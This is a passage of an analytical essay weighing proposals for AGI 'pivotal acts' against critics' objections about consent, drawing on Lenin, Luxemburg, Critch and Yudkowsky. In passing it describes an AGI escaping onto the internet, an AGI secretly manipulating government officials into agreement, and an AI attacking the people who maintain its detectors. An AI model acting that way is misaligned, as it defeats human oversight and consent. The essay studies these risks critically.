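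Soares is also describing his own colleagues and friends. He can observe how they talk to each other, which an outsider can't, but he is badly placed to notice a bias they all share. The word "serious" makes the claim harder to test, because a reader can't tell whether a researcher who wanted to impose his own values would count as serious. Alignment researchers also might not make the decision. If laboratory owners or government officials controlled the AGI, their characters would matter at least as much, and Soares offers no evidence about them.

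One of his own readers, commenting on LessWrong, did not take egalitarianism for granted. He asked why a small group shouldn't decide how the future goes, since the goal ought to be good decisions, regardless of how many people make them. The commenter said that the abolition of slavery and the moon landing hadn't looked much like worldwide collaborations, and that most societies have expected small groups with great influence to choose a direction wisely and unilaterally. He also didn't want a detailed script for the future.

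A defender of the essay largely agreed with him, and thought that applying CEV to all humans was the sensible choice, partly because people can coordinate around that more easily than around any subset. But the defender guessed that Soares would see the matter differently if the best method turned out to use only the smartest 1%, and said that nobody should throw away most of the future's value for the sake of "performative egalitarianism".

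This suggests that at least some defenders include everyone because they expect that to produce the best result. That is a real reason, and people who hold it may behave very well. But it gives those without power no right to be included, since the person in power could drop them as soon as he became convinced that a narrower group would choose better.

### The footnote about his own wishes

In a footnote, Soares compares applying CEV to himself alone with applying it to all of humanity. He guesses that the difference would be "nothing", or at most minor, because he cares about fairness and about humanity's ability to choose its own future, so his extrapolated wishes would probably be to carry out humanity's.

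A critic would still object to the footnote, because it would let one person speak for everyone. Someone who believes that his considered wishes match humanity's has little reason to ask other people about theirs. If they object, he can conclude that they haven't thought long enough, so no objection could show him that he was wrong. A sincere fanatic could write the same footnote with equal conviction, and the people under his control could not read his mind to tell the difference.

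Soares's guess also gives him no reason to use his own wishes instead of everyone's. If he is right, the choice makes no difference, but if he is wrong, using his own would impose them on billions of people, while using humanity's would disadvantage only him. He evidently doesn't want to run CEV on himself, and says elsewhere in the essay that he is not "a supervillain" who would shape the future to his personal taste. So the footnote is better evidence of his confidence than of his plans. That confidence is worrying because a developer who shared it might see less need for outside checks during the emergency.

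### Whether any handover can be neutral

The longest exchange under the essay on LessWrong began with a commenter who was "disappointed" by it. He objected to the idea that the future could be great "on its own terms", because a future has no terms of its own and only people judge it. He read Soares as saying that developers could avoid privileging any morals by passing control to a neutral procedure, and replied that no such procedure exists. He argued that people's values would not all converge even after long reflection, and that where they ended up would depend on where they began and how someone had set up the reflection.

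He borrowed an analogy from the writer Scott Alexander. On the San Francisco Bay Area's rail network, the Red Line and the Green Line share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland and then separate. People who follow different moral theories agree about nearly every case they meet, like passengers on that shared stretch. An AGI that could remake the world would carry them far past West Oakland, where their theories lead to very different places. Even one person may find that he had been following two theories at once and dislikes where each of them leads.

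Rob Bensinger, who had helped Soares edit the essay, answered that the present is better off because the Romans could not lock in their values, and that one can believe this without believing in an essence of goodness. He also expected more convergence than the commenter did. He thought people would probably come to agree about whether to enslave others, even if they didn't agree about chocolate or vanilla ice cream, and that they could satisfy most tastes like the latter by living differently in a very large universe. He added that human brains are similar and that people with conflicting values can negotiate.

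In one of his examples, he expected the extrapolated wishes of a Catholic and a hedonic utilitarian (someone who holds that only pleasure and suffering matter) to end up agreeing, because he thought that Catholicism is false and wouldn't survive reflection. He added that he would bet against hedonic utilitarianism too, and that CEV spares everyone from having to make such bets in advance. But a Catholic deciding whether to trust the handover would notice that one of its advocates already expected Catholicism not to survive it, and could reasonably want a say in how the AI decides what counts as "knowing more".

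Bensinger then said that "neutral" could mean free of human values or free of choices that are arbitrary from a human point of view. He agreed that nothing is neutral in the first sense and said that Soares had never claimed otherwise. As for the second, he said it was an open empirical question how many arbitrary choices CEV requires, and guessed that there would be few or none on the moral questions with the highest stakes. By "fingerprints" Soares had meant the operators' personal values, as distinct from other people's.

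Bensinger had compared morality to chess, whose rules people can be wrong about and can look up. The commenter objected that he might learn every fact about fish and still be unsure how much to care about their suffering. In his view, part of that doubt comes from having to model his own preferences, which he could reasonably do in more than one way. Two honest programmers could therefore write versions of CEV that reached different answers without either making a factual mistake. He thought that many versions would be about equally good and that people could live with having to choose one.

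The commenter seems to have the stronger argument on this narrower point. Bensinger's guess may be right, but nobody has built anything like CEV, so there is no evidence yet that the choices are few or harmless. This weakens the claim that it shouldn't matter who does the job, though it doesn't refute Soares's aim, since a procedure can reflect human values without favoring its operator's. If several defensible procedures lead to different futures, it matters who picks one, and a critic would say that nobody should make that choice without the authority to choose for everyone else.

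Declining to choose can also do harm. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter named quinn strongly endorsed the essay and had argued in talks that the danger of lock-in obliges people to fight only against bad outcomes, not for their own idea of a good one. He was most troubled by a hypothetical button that would end all suffering but lock in his own opinions about flourishing. Refusing to press it would preserve people's freedom to choose, including the freedom to torture. A developer in charge of a handover would face smaller versions of this choice, such as whether the process may ever permit slavery. Most people would want the developer to rule that out, even though doing so would let the developer's own values influence the outcome.

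### Motive and effect

A developer who says he does not want to rule is describing a motive, but whether he rules depends on what he can do to other people and what they can do about it. Suppose two developers have each stopped every rival AGI project in the world, one intending to be a dictator and the other intending to hand over power exactly as Soares recommends. Afterward, both could shut down any laboratory and threaten any government, and outsiders could not be sure which one they were dealing with.

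A well-meaning actor would have to govern for a while, even if he did not want to. To keep the world safe until the handover, he would need to decide what research to forbid, how closely to watch people, and what to do to those who broke the ban. He would also decide when the danger was over, which process to begin then, and whom to include in it. These are decisions a government makes, and the people bound by them would have no way to remove him.

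Soares could reply that the extent of this rule matters a great deal. An operator who enforced a single ban for a few years and left everything else to existing governments would control far less of people's lives than an ordinary dictator. That's true, and it is a good reason to prefer a narrow act and an early handover. But the operator's character can only make such limits more likely. Whether people who take emergency power give it back is a question for historical evidence. The limits would be much more secure if somebody else could enforce them. A developer whom others could dismiss would rule less than one whom nobody could, even if the first were vain and ambitious and the second humble.

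Some critics are wrong to infer from the scale of a pivotal act that its defenders want to dominate everyone, and Soares's essay is decent evidence that he does not. But the people living under such an act would need some way to refuse or end it, and the essay leaves that to the conscience of whoever is in control.

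## The critics' argument that necessity claims bypass consent

Soares relies on the good character of whoever ends up controlling an AGI, but critics of necessity claims have an objection that would hold even if that person's character were good. They object that a person who says he had no choice is asking others to excuse him from getting their agreement, and that he tends to say it when nobody can refuse. Writers made this complaint about kings, ministers and revolutionaries long before anyone made it about AI developers. The best older version is more careful than most of the recent ones.

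### The tyrant's plea

Milton gave the complaint its best-known phrase in *Paradise Lost*. In Book IV, Satan reaches Eden intending to ruin Adam and Eve. Watching them, he says that he pities them and could even love them, but that "public reason just" compels him to do what he would otherwise abhor. The narrator remarks that Satan excused his deeds with necessity, "The Tyrants plea".

Satan's speech has most of what a politician would put in such a plea. He is reluctant, claims to act for the public, and blames someone else for forcing him. He also reveals that his public reason includes honor, empire and revenge. Readers learn this because Milton lets them overhear Satan when he thinks he is alone, while people who hear the plea from an actual ruler get only the public version.

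William Pitt the Younger, who became British prime minister, made the point more generally in a speech to the House of Commons, which Reed, in *pitt on tyranny*, dates to 18 November 1783. Supporters of a bill to change how Britain governed India had said it was necessary. Pitt replied that people had always pleaded necessity to justify the illegal use of power, and called it "the argument of tyrants" and "the creed of slaves". WIST, a quotation website, has the longer passage but misdates it to 1793. The remark about slaves is aimed at the audience, because people who accept the plea whenever a ruler makes it will soon accept everything he does.

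This argument proves less than Pitt wanted. Even if every tyrant pleads necessity, it doesn't follow that everyone who pleads necessity is a tyrant. A captain who throws cargo overboard to save a sinking ship makes the same plea, and he may well be telling the truth. If honest and dishonest people both plead necessity, the plea alone is no reason to condemn someone or to believe him.

In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), for example, Michael Huemer, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, reluctantly saw the force of the necessity plea. Until then, he had not known of any very strong argument against libertarianism. He argued that technology keeps getting more powerful and cheaper to use, and that almost anything that can do great good can also do great harm. If this continues, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everything, and among eight billion people, at least one would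 want to. Huemer doubted that governments could identify every dangerous technology in time or that defenses would keep up with attacks. The remaining option he could think of was to watch everyone all the time, and he asked readers for a better one.

One reader answered that the state has historically been the best tool for a small group to ruin a whole people. Huemer agreed, but said that this left open how to deal with the risk from crazy individuals. He also thought that any such monitoring should apply especially to government officials. It isn't clear who would do that monitoring, but the proposal at least shows that a person can plead necessity without asking for unsupervised power.

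### Lenin's case for a vanguard

The word "vanguardism" comes from the politics of Vladimir Lenin, who led the Bolsheviks, the party that took power in Russia in 1917. In *What is to be Done*, Lenin (1902) claimed that workers on their own could develop only "trade union consciousness", the understanding that they should combine and bargain with employers. He wrote that the wider political understanding a revolution needed could come to them "only from without", and that a party of professional revolutionaries would have to bring it. He wanted that party to be small and "as secret as possible".

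Lenin had practical reasons for the secrecy. The tsar's police arrested organizers, and he thought a dozen wise men would be much harder for them to unearth than a hundred fools. He also expected some workers to become revolutionary theorists themselves. Scholars disagree about how elitist the theory was. *Consciousness from without* (1995), an article in *Science and Society*, disputes the usual reading and holds that Lenin's claim is compatible with workers freeing themselves. It would therefore be unfair to treat the pamphlet as a plan for dictatorship, though it does contain the premise a vanguard needs, that a few people understand the interests of the many better than most people do themselves.

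On the evening of 24 October 1917 (6 November in the modern calendar), Lenin wrote a much more urgent document, his *Letter To Central Committee Members*, first published in 1924. He told his party's leaders to arrest the government that night and warned that delay would be "fatal". A vote was due the next day, and he thought that waiting for it would be a disaster or an empty formality, because the people had the right to settle such questions "not by a vote, but by force". He wrote that who should take power was "not important at present", and that any body would do if it declared that it would give up power only to the true representatives of the people's interests. He added that the political purpose of the seizure would become clear afterwards.

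The letter may be better evidence of how Lenin argued than of what he controlled. He was in hiding when he wrote it, and according to the introduction to another translation, *Lenin Urges the Immediate Seizure of Power*, some readers see the letter as an attempt to force a decision on colleagues who were running events without him.

The promise to hand over power was soon tested when Russians elected a Constituent Assembly and a rival socialist party won. In *Theses On The Constituent Assembly*, Lenin (1917) first called the old demand for such an assembly perfectly legitimate, then gave reasons for ignoring the result. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Constituent Assembly* summarizes those reasons. Lenin argued that the ballot had not separated the members of the winning party who supported the October revolution from those who opposed it. He also argued that the soviets, the workers'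 councils through which the Bolsheviks governed, were a higher form of democracy because they represented the true interests of the working masses. In January 1918 the Bolsheviks dissolved the assembly, which had met for thirteen hours according to the encyclopedia article *The Russian Revolution (pamphlet)*.

Lenin had a detailed program and meant to carry it out, while Soares wants other people to decide what the future should contain. But the order of events is uncomfortably similar. Both put the emergency first and the settlement later, and both thought it mattered little who carried out the emergency step if the job was done properly. In October Lenin promised to give way to the people's true representatives, and by December he was explaining why the representatives they had elected were not the true ones. Anyone who promises a handover while holding all the power can always make a similar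 claim. CEV, which would act on what people would want if they were wiser, would give that person an unusually sophisticated way to make it.

### Luxemburg's charge

Rosa Luxemburg, a Marxist revolutionary active in Germany, wrote *The Russian Revolution* in 1918 as a critical ally of the Bolsheviks, and her colleague Paul Levi later published it (Luxemburg, 1922). She praised them for daring to take power when socialists elsewhere had not. She thought the emergency was real. The Bolsheviks faced a world war and a German occupation, and workers in other countries had failed to help them. She wrote that producing "the finest democracy" in such conditions would be superhuman, and she regarded what they had done as the understandable result of a chain of causes that lay mostly outside Russia.

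She objected to what they did next. The danger begins, she wrote, when they "make a virtue of necessity" and want to turn tactics that circumstances forced on them into a complete theory. They were now recommending this theory to workers in other countries as a model.

Luxemburg's charge can hold even if the claimant had no choice, whereas denying the emergency means claiming that he had one. A battlefield surgeon who amputates without anesthetic may have done the only thing he could, and nobody should blame him for it. But if he goes home and teaches the method to his students as good surgery, the conditions on the battlefield do not excuse that mistake. An excuse for one act in one set of conditions does not justify a doctrine, which also covers acts that nobody has yet been forced into.

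This makes her charge harder to answer with forecasts. Even if a defender of pivotal acts proved that rivals would build unaligned AGI and that nothing else would stop them, the defender would not have answered it. The charge also fits the AI case because of timing. The Bolsheviks built their theory after the emergency had arrived, but the theory of pivotal acts came years before anyone had an AGI, when there was still time to arrange for someone with more authority to act.

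Defenders have a fair answer to the literal charge. Soares calls a competent worldwide collaboration ideal, and Yudkowsky chose the example of melting GPUs partly because it is frightening. Neither presents acting alone as a model of how people should govern themselves. Their more recent campaign for a worldwide halt also suggests that they kept the theory open to revision. The charge would apply better to a developer who treated their argument as standing permission and stopped looking for alternatives.

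Luxemburg also argued for democracy during the emergency, not just after it. As she read it, Lenin's theory assumed that the party had a ready-made formula and needed only to apply it. She thought that no such formula existed. Force could tear things down, but building something new meant solving many practical problems that no program had foreseen, and only experience could show which attempts were failing. Learning from experience required elections, a free press and people who were allowed to disagree. She wrote that freedom is "always and exclusively freedom for the one who thinks differently", and said that she meant this as a practical point about how societies correct their mistakes. She expected that if the Bolsheviks suppressed public life, a few dozen leaders would run everything while selected workers came to meetings to applaud them.

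A defender could use part of Luxemburg's argument, since she thought force could tear things down, and a pivotal act is mostly tearing down. But somebody would have to enforce the resulting ban, and the enforcers would often be wrong about what to forbid. The people whose computers they had destroyed would be best able to point out these mistakes.

Luxemburg would also have objected to Soares's plan for a handover after the emergency, which is very close to an idea she mocked. She wrote that socialist democracy does not arrive as "some sort of Christmas present" for people who have loyally supported a handful of dictators in the meantime. It has to begin as soon as the party takes power.

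Nobody tried her alternative. She thought conditions in Russia were bound to distort any policy, so her own account doesn't show that broad participation would have worked there. Participation would be even harder in an emergency that lasted a few hours.

### How the plea works

These older arguments describe a sequence, although none of the writers sets it out in this form:

1. The person who wants to act judges whether there is an emergency.
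2. Outsiders can't easily check his evidence.
3. The urgency rules out deliberation.
4. If he succeeds, nobody is left who could hold him to account.

In the AI case, the people who judge the danger would often be the people who gained power by acting on it. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, which works on the accountability of automated systems, object to how forecasters arrive at such judgments. They point out that published probabilities of AGI are expert opinions about something unprecedented, and that nobody can measure them by repeated trials, as with a coin. They also object that people first assume AGI is coming and then treat the assumption as a constraint on every other policy, when whether to build it should itself be a policy decision. They are right that these numbers are opinions, but people must often act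 on opinions, and a careful one is better than none. The problem for consent is that the decision to act would rest on the developer's own opinion.

Outsiders also find the evidence hard to assess. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They conclude that the scenarios can't be proven or disproven, only judged for plausibility. That seems too strong, since researchers can test parts of a scenario, such as whether a system tries to evade oversight. It is closer to the truth for what a developer would have to claim when carrying out a pivotal act, that their own AGI is safe and the next one won't be, because the developer would hold most of the evidence.

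In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, observes that public debate becomes "a luxury we cannot afford" if extinction is at stake. He was writing about AI company leaders, but Lenin's refusal to wait one day for a vote is a clearer case. Time can really be short, but the claimant's own earlier actions can be the reason. A developer who works in secret for three years and then announces that the world has a week to decide has used up most of the time available for debate.

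Someone who breaks the law in an emergency and pleads necessity usually has to persuade a court afterwards, and knows this when deciding to act. A developer who succeeded in a pivotal act using machines that could coerce governments would never have to justify it to anyone who could rule against them.

Each of these conditions is common and mostly harmless on its own. Doctors judge emergencies that their patients can't assess, and pilots act without asking passengers to vote. The four are dangerous together because each of the last three removes a chance to catch a mistake in the first. Suppose that one claimant in five is wrong about the emergency, and that independent review, open debate and the fear of later punishment would each stop half of the mistaken acts that reached them. Then 2.5% of claimants would go ahead in error, compared with 20% without those checks. The same checks would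 also stop or delay some people who were right, as the defenders object, and in the case of AGI one such delay could be fatal.

A real emergency might look just like this from outside, so critics go too far when they treat the sequence as proof of bad faith. The claimant may be neither lying nor mistaken, but the sequence shows that other people have no good reason to take his word for it. This version of the objection doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so it isn't weakened if Soares is right that his colleagues do not want to rule.

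### What critics of AI actually attack

Few critics who make this kind of argument about AI explicitly apply it to pivotal acts. Those who do, such as Critch and Belfield, mostly work on AI safety themselves. The others write about related subjects, and judging how much of what they say applies to pivotal acts takes some care.

Lincoln Cannon, a philosopher and software engineer who co-founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association, comes closest. In *The Vanguardism Trap*, he discusses a friend's complaint about a "stench of fascism" among rationalists, the online community around Yudkowsky's writings. Cannon thinks a better name for it is vanguardism, which he defines as a trained elite overriding the judgment of the untrained many, usually because the stakes are supposedly too high for the many to deliberate. He finds the same pattern in Plato's philosopher-kings and in misused priesthood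 authority within his own Mormon tradition. In both cases, people who claim to see more clearly also claim that they should govern.

Cannon thinks a few rationalists believe good ethics can be deduced from clear thinking. More of them, he thinks, make the subtler mistake of assuming that the two go together, so that whoever understands the facts best should also settle questions of value. He responds by citing the American philosopher John Dewey, who saw democracy mainly as a way for people to form their values together and decide what to do about the facts, which an expert can't do for them.

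Cannon names no one who reasons this way, and his target is the centralized control of AI in general. But Soares says that the competence needed to solve alignment tends to come with a willingness to give up power, which is a version of the link Cannon distrusts. Dewey's point also applies here, though less strongly than it may seem, because hardly anyone needs a public debate to establish that human extinction would be bad. But people could reasonably disagree about how much risk of extinction they would accept to avoid living under a developer with unlimited power, and an expert's forecast can't settle that for them.

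Cannon's argument is weakest in its remedy, decentralization. Defenders of pivotal acts fear the spread of AGI to many builders more than anything else. If they are right, decentralization would increase the danger, and he doesn't discuss that possibility.

O'Sullivan mainly attacks the leaders of AI companies. He thinks that by warning of extinction while building the technology, people like Sam Altman of OpenAI make themselves look indispensable and escape public control. He calls the process "the manufacture of inevitability". Executives announce that AGI is coming, investors and researchers act on the announcement, and the money makes AGI more likely to arrive. Each company also cites its less careful competitors as a reason to hurry. A small group ends up with great power and describes this as a tragic necessity.

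This describes well how a prediction can help bring about the emergency it predicts, but it fits Yudkowsky and Soares badly. O'Sullivan includes Yudkowsky's early work in his history of the idea, but his main explanation is profit, and people who want governments to shut the industry down are not protecting its profits. He also notes that forecasters have repeatedly promised human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-twentieth century. That record is a reason for caution about dates, but it doesn't show that today's forecasters are wrong. A warning that arises from somebody's interests can also still be true.

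Émile Torres criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares directly, on different grounds. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru are known for the acronym TESCREAL, which names a group of ideologies ranging from transhumanism to longtermism. Bareis and colleagues describe their joint work as a map of where the discussion of existential risk came from. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding that they want to build superintelligence once it is safe. Torres also argues that they use "humanity" to include posthuman successors who might replace our species. Torres quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and enjoyed themselves, although Yudkowsky added that nobody faces that choice.

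Torres agrees that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but denies that anyone could ever build a controllable one. Torres ends the essay by calling for a permanent ban. If Torres is right, a pivotal act that relies on a controlled superintelligence could never work.

The charge of concealment is harder to assess. MIRI has said in print that it would be tragic never to build smarter-than-human systems, and Torres quotes the passage, so the view is hardly secret. Still, people who agreed to emergency measures to save humanity would be entitled to know what those carrying them out meant by "humanity", because their consent to one future would not extend to a different one.

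Torres doesn't explain who would enforce a permanent ban, and the blogger Vivek Haldar thinks enforcement would be the worst part. In *AI doomers will doom us*, Haldar objects to Yudkowsky's proposal for a moratorium backed by air strikes on data centers. He argues that enforcers would have to inspect every data center and chip factory and watch for unusual electricity use. Since people can also train AI on ordinary processors, the enforcers would have to police all computing. He expects the body in charge to operate "outside democratic and judicial guardrails" and then start banning other technologies.

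This matters to critics who favor an agreement over a pivotal act, because their own objection would then apply to the agreement. But the most important step in Haldar's argument is an assumption that a body that monitors computers would be free of courts and parliaments. It need not be, and a treaty could specify who oversees it and how a country leaves. Governments that negotiated the treaty would at least have been able to refuse. Their consent would be imperfect, because many of them do not answer to their people, but the developer of a pivotal act would not offer any form of consent.

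### Nobody consented to AGI either

The critics say a pivotal act needs permission, but a defender can reply that the AI companies never had permission either. If a project has a 10% chance of killing everyone, its managers are exposing about eight billion people to that risk and have asked almost none of them. O'Sullivan himself says that we seem to have conceded our future to a small group of technologists. Doing nothing isn't neutral, because it leaves everyone subject to a decision they had no part in.

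This is one of the defenders' better arguments. It means critics can't simply compare a world with consent to a world without it. People also don't normally need a wrongdoer's agreement to stop him. For example, someone who sees a drunk driver heading for a crowd may block the road without asking him.

The critics' rejoinder is that one breach of consent does not authorize someone else to commit a second. Suppose that the only way to stop the drunk driver were to drive a truck with unreliable brakes through the same crowd. The first driver's recklessness wouldn't settle whether that was permissible, since the people in the crowd had done nothing wrong and would now face two dangers. A pivotal act of the kind Yudkowsky described would affect at least three groups:

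- Rival developers, who are imposing a risk on everyone and have a weak claim to be left alone.
- The owners of all the other GPUs, most of whom are not trying to build AGI.
- Everyone on Earth, whom the developer would expose to the chance that his own AGI is misaligned.

The argument from the first breach justifies overriding only the rival developers, not the other two groups, which include the people whose lack of consent was the original complaint. The developer would also have helped create the emergency by building an AGI himself. Luxemburg could excuse the Bolsheviks because she thought others had caused most of their emergency.

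A defender might answer that killing everyone overrides their wishes far more completely than destroying their computers does, so anyone who cares about consent should prefer the smaller violation. Some critics would reject the comparison. Müller and Spielkamp favor approaches in which benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh the violation of a basic right, and they distrust calculations in which a tiny chance of extinction, multiplied by countless future people, outweighs every present concern. But the defenders' case doesn't need that multiplication. Yudkowsky thinks that the people alive today will almost certainly die, and their right to life has to count too. A critic who treated consent as absolute would have to let everyone die rather than destroy some people's graphics cards without their consent, which very few people would accept.

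The rejoinder is more convincing as a claim about authority. If the AI companies have wronged everyone by not asking them, everyone has the grievance, so the public or its governments should decide how to respond. A competitor's failure to consult people doesn't entitle a developer, who hasn't consulted them either, to act on their behalf. The developer would have to justify the act on its own merits, including its chance of killing people, and the competitor's conduct would be only part of the case.

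The hardest remaining case for the critics is the one defenders expect, in which there is no time to ask anybody. If a rival were about to switch on an AGI that was certain to kill everyone, hardly anyone would want the developer to wait for a parliament to convene. But a developer who has spent years building an AGI with this moment in mind could have sought authority during those years, and he can't honestly blame the lack of time if he didn't ask because he expected a refusal.

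## A third position: stopping dangerous AI without one developer acting alone

Andrew Critch thinks a developer who foresees an emergency should use the time before it to involve other people. He shares the defenders' fear of unsafe projects and even wants humanity to have the means to destroy dangerous computers. But he denies that the first company to control an AGI should plan to shut down the others, and he argued in two 2022 posts that merely having such a plan does harm.

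### What else a developer could do

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch calls an action forcible if it violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. His examples are hacking competitors to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, flooding the media with AI-written campaigns to get competitors shut down by law, and demonstrating a powerful threat before bargaining with them.

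At social events he had heard people say that some AI company should melt all the chip factories as soon as it got an AGI. Some were joking, but at least a dozen people seriously argued for such acts, telling him that companies should use force "because otherwise it won't get done". He wrote the post partly to answer them and partly to discourage the jokes, which could frighten people who took them literally.

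People who seriously proposed a pivotal act went straight from the danger of rival projects to attacking those projects. Critch answers that a developer can instead use what it has learned to persuade outsiders. A company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it has an AGI, and it can demonstrate them to influential people who had not thought them possible or worrying. Those people can then help bring in regulation.

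Suppose a company finds that its newest model can break into most banks. It could keep this ability secret and save it for use against rivals, or demonstrate it to banking regulators under controlled conditions. The regulators could then press for inspections of every developer, including this company, which nobody would inspect if it acted alone.

Critch first described this as supporting "legitimate" global regulation. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post, a reader objected that the word blurs several claims. Someone who calls a COVID test illegitimate might mean that it doesn't work, that it has side effects, or that a regulator hasn't approved it. Critch agreed and rewrote the passage using the phrase "a broader base of consensual actors". The new wording is better because it gives the reason for preferring outside help, that more of the people affected would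 have agreed to what happens.

One commenter proposed a compromise in which a group builds a safe AGI, tries to convince governments to act, and shuts down other projects itself only if that fails. Two problems came up in the discussion. The group might turn to shutdowns so early that they became the whole plan. It might also use the AGI to do the persuading, and could go from ordinary lobbying to secretly controlling governments. If the AGI manipulated officials into agreeing, they would not have consented in any useful sense. Even an honest demonstration of the AGI could start an arms race if it was impressive enough to persuade a government.

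### Who should hold the off switch

Critch agrees that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. But he disagrees that AGI developers should be the ones planning to build these tools. He suggests non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy that disables electronics, which would do less damage to everything else than bombs would.

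A government might reasonably want a way to shut down an AI system that is about to cause a catastrophe. It shouldn't give that power to the developer's main competitor, which would profit from every false alarm and might have the same flaw in its own system. If a separate body holds the power, the competitor has to convince someone who gains nothing from a shutdown.

Yudkowsky replied that developing such tools for humanity as a whole sounded "obviously impossible in real life". He told Critch to first get a ban on gain-of-function research (experiments that make viruses more dangerous), which should be vastly simpler. Until then, he regarded the proposal as a fairytale about what people wouldn't need to do in a brighter world. Critch answered that if he were betting from outside the universe, he might take Yudkowsky's side, but he didn't think giving up on mainstream institutions was productive.

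That is a large concession. Critch wasn't claiming that governments would probably cooperate, so evidence that they probably won't is not enough to refute him. His case also depends on how governments' chances of cooperating change when a developer openly prepares to act without them.

### What the plan does before anyone carries it out

Most discussion of pivotal acts is about whether the act itself would work. Critch asks what happens during the years in which an institution is preparing for one, and he makes four predictions:

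- **Distrust outside.** The project must hire people who can tolerate a hostile stance toward the rest of the world. They will be bad at forming honest partnerships, and other institutions will avoid them.
- **Distrust inside.** As the team grows, its members will know each other less well, and a new hire who questions the plan may look like a future traitor. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that a chief executive would be uneasy about employing people who are willing to attack other companies for the greater good. One of them might leave with the AGI on a thumb drive and use it against the executive.
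- **Rash use.** Once the team has a powerful system, its members will feel pressure to "finally make a difference" before competitors can stop them or defend themselves.
- **Fear and racing.** Rivals will learn of the plan, perhaps from departing staff. They will fear for their property and even their physical safety, and will take more risks to get an AGI first.

Nobody has tested these predictions directly, so the only evidence is indirect. A proper test would compare developers who had such a plan with developers who did not, but Critch observed that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to have one.

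The prediction that outsiders would distrust the developer has the most support. Writers such as Torres and Haldar were deeply suspicious of people who had no AGI and had only written about what should happen. Yudkowsky expected every laboratory owner and government to refuse if they understood what a pivotal act involved. A well-funded company preparing one would presumably cause more alarm, although some of the existing suspicion has other causes.

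The prediction about racing has less support. One commenter thought that companies already had more than enough reasons to race, so intending to carry out a pivotal act would add little. Critch's own observation supports this, since companies were competing to build AGI though none appeared to plan such an act. Still, expecting a rival to destroy its computers would give a company, or the country that hosts it, a reason to strike first, which the prospect of losing customers does not.

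Another reply was that the group's original intention would hardly matter once it had an aligned AGI, because the AGI would persuade its makers to act alone if that was a good idea and dissuade them if it wasn't. This might be true when the group makes its decision, but it doesn't address the distrust that would have built up over the preceding years. Rivals would also have little reason to rely on the judgment of an AGI they couldn't examine, and if it turned out to be misaligned, its advice would itself be dangerous.

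There is also an asymmetry that makes Critch's argument stronger than it first appears. The costs of the plan arise whether or not the company ever gets to use it, while the benefit arises only if that company is first to control an AGI. Suppose that it has a 20% chance of being first, and that its act would then save humanity 30% of the time. The plan therefore rescues at most 6% of the cases in which agreement fails. If agreement would otherwise have a 25% chance of saving everyone, the plan is worthwhile only if it lowers that chance by less than about five percentage points. (This leaves out the possibility that humanity survives with neither.)

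A defender who puts the chance of agreement at 1% can dismiss this, since the plan could then lower that chance by at most one percentage point. So even if all four of Critch's predictions are true, their importance depends on how likely cooperation was to begin with.

### From one act to many

In his second post, Critch favored a *pivotal process* over a pivotal act. Both are ways to reach a *pivotal outcome*, a change large enough to move humanity from a dangerous path onto a safe one, but a pivotal process divides the change among many actors instead of leaving it all to one.

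His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of EMP emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. One institution could impose this on the world. Alternatively, some companies could design the emitters, others could build them, and each government could decide whether to install them in its own territory. The equipment might be identical in both cases, but in the second, each participant could refuse to do its part or stop if something went wrong.

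Critch agreed with Yudkowsky that no weak action by an AGI could stop everyone else from building one. But if only something very powerful and unsafe could do the job alone, he thought, that was a reason not to have anyone do it alone. He did not predict that a shared process would succeed, but he expected it to be safer, because people could carry it out piece by piece without changing the whole world at once. He also expected it to be easier in practice, because it would not constantly alarm everyone else or require a company to recruit people who think like villains.

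Rob Bensinger replied that a "safer" choice can mean one that is less likely to *cause* a disaster or one that a disaster is less likely to *follow*. His example was American regulators blocking COVID tests early in the pandemic, which reduced the harm that faulty tests could do, but many more people suffered for lack of testing. Likewise, a project that waits for everyone's agreement is less likely to destroy the world itself, but somebody else may destroy it in the meantime. The distinction is a good one, and Critch's arguments mostly concern the first kind of safety.

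Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters and monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He also asked whether the plan included drones to kill political leaders who resisted. His tone is sarcastic, but the problem is real, because one country that stayed out could host the AGI that killed everyone. A pivotal process would therefore need either unanimous agreement or some coercion. Coercion by many governments under published rules would have broader consent than coercion by a company, though the countries that refused might still object.

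A commenter who had built hardware and software systems for a living wrote that, as far as he knew, non-nuclear EMP devices still relied on chemical warheads, so the emitters might amount to missiles. Stopping a suspected AI in China or Russia would then mean firing a missile into another country. He also outlined a monitoring system that would be hard to hack. Many computers would inspect internet traffic, and each could send only a fixed form of alert to a separate supervising machine. People would review the alert before anything was fired.

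He was more worried about whether the system could recognize a rogue AI at all, since he wasn't convinced that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any definite behavior. Another commenter argued that a very sensitive detector would shut down computers everywhere, while a less sensitive one would miss the AI. A precise detector would need regular software updates to keep up with new kinds of AI, and an AI could attack the people who write them. Even if a detector monitoring a billion computers wrongly flagged only one in a million each year, it would order 1,000 strikes a year on innocent owners.

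Critch had said that his example was simplified and needed much more detail, so these objections don't refute the general idea. Some also apply to a pivotal act, because machines released to destroy dangerous computers would have to tell which ones were dangerous. But readers could find the faults in Critch's example because he had published it, whereas Yudkowsky had not published the act he considered easiest.

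### "Humanity should do X" is not a plan

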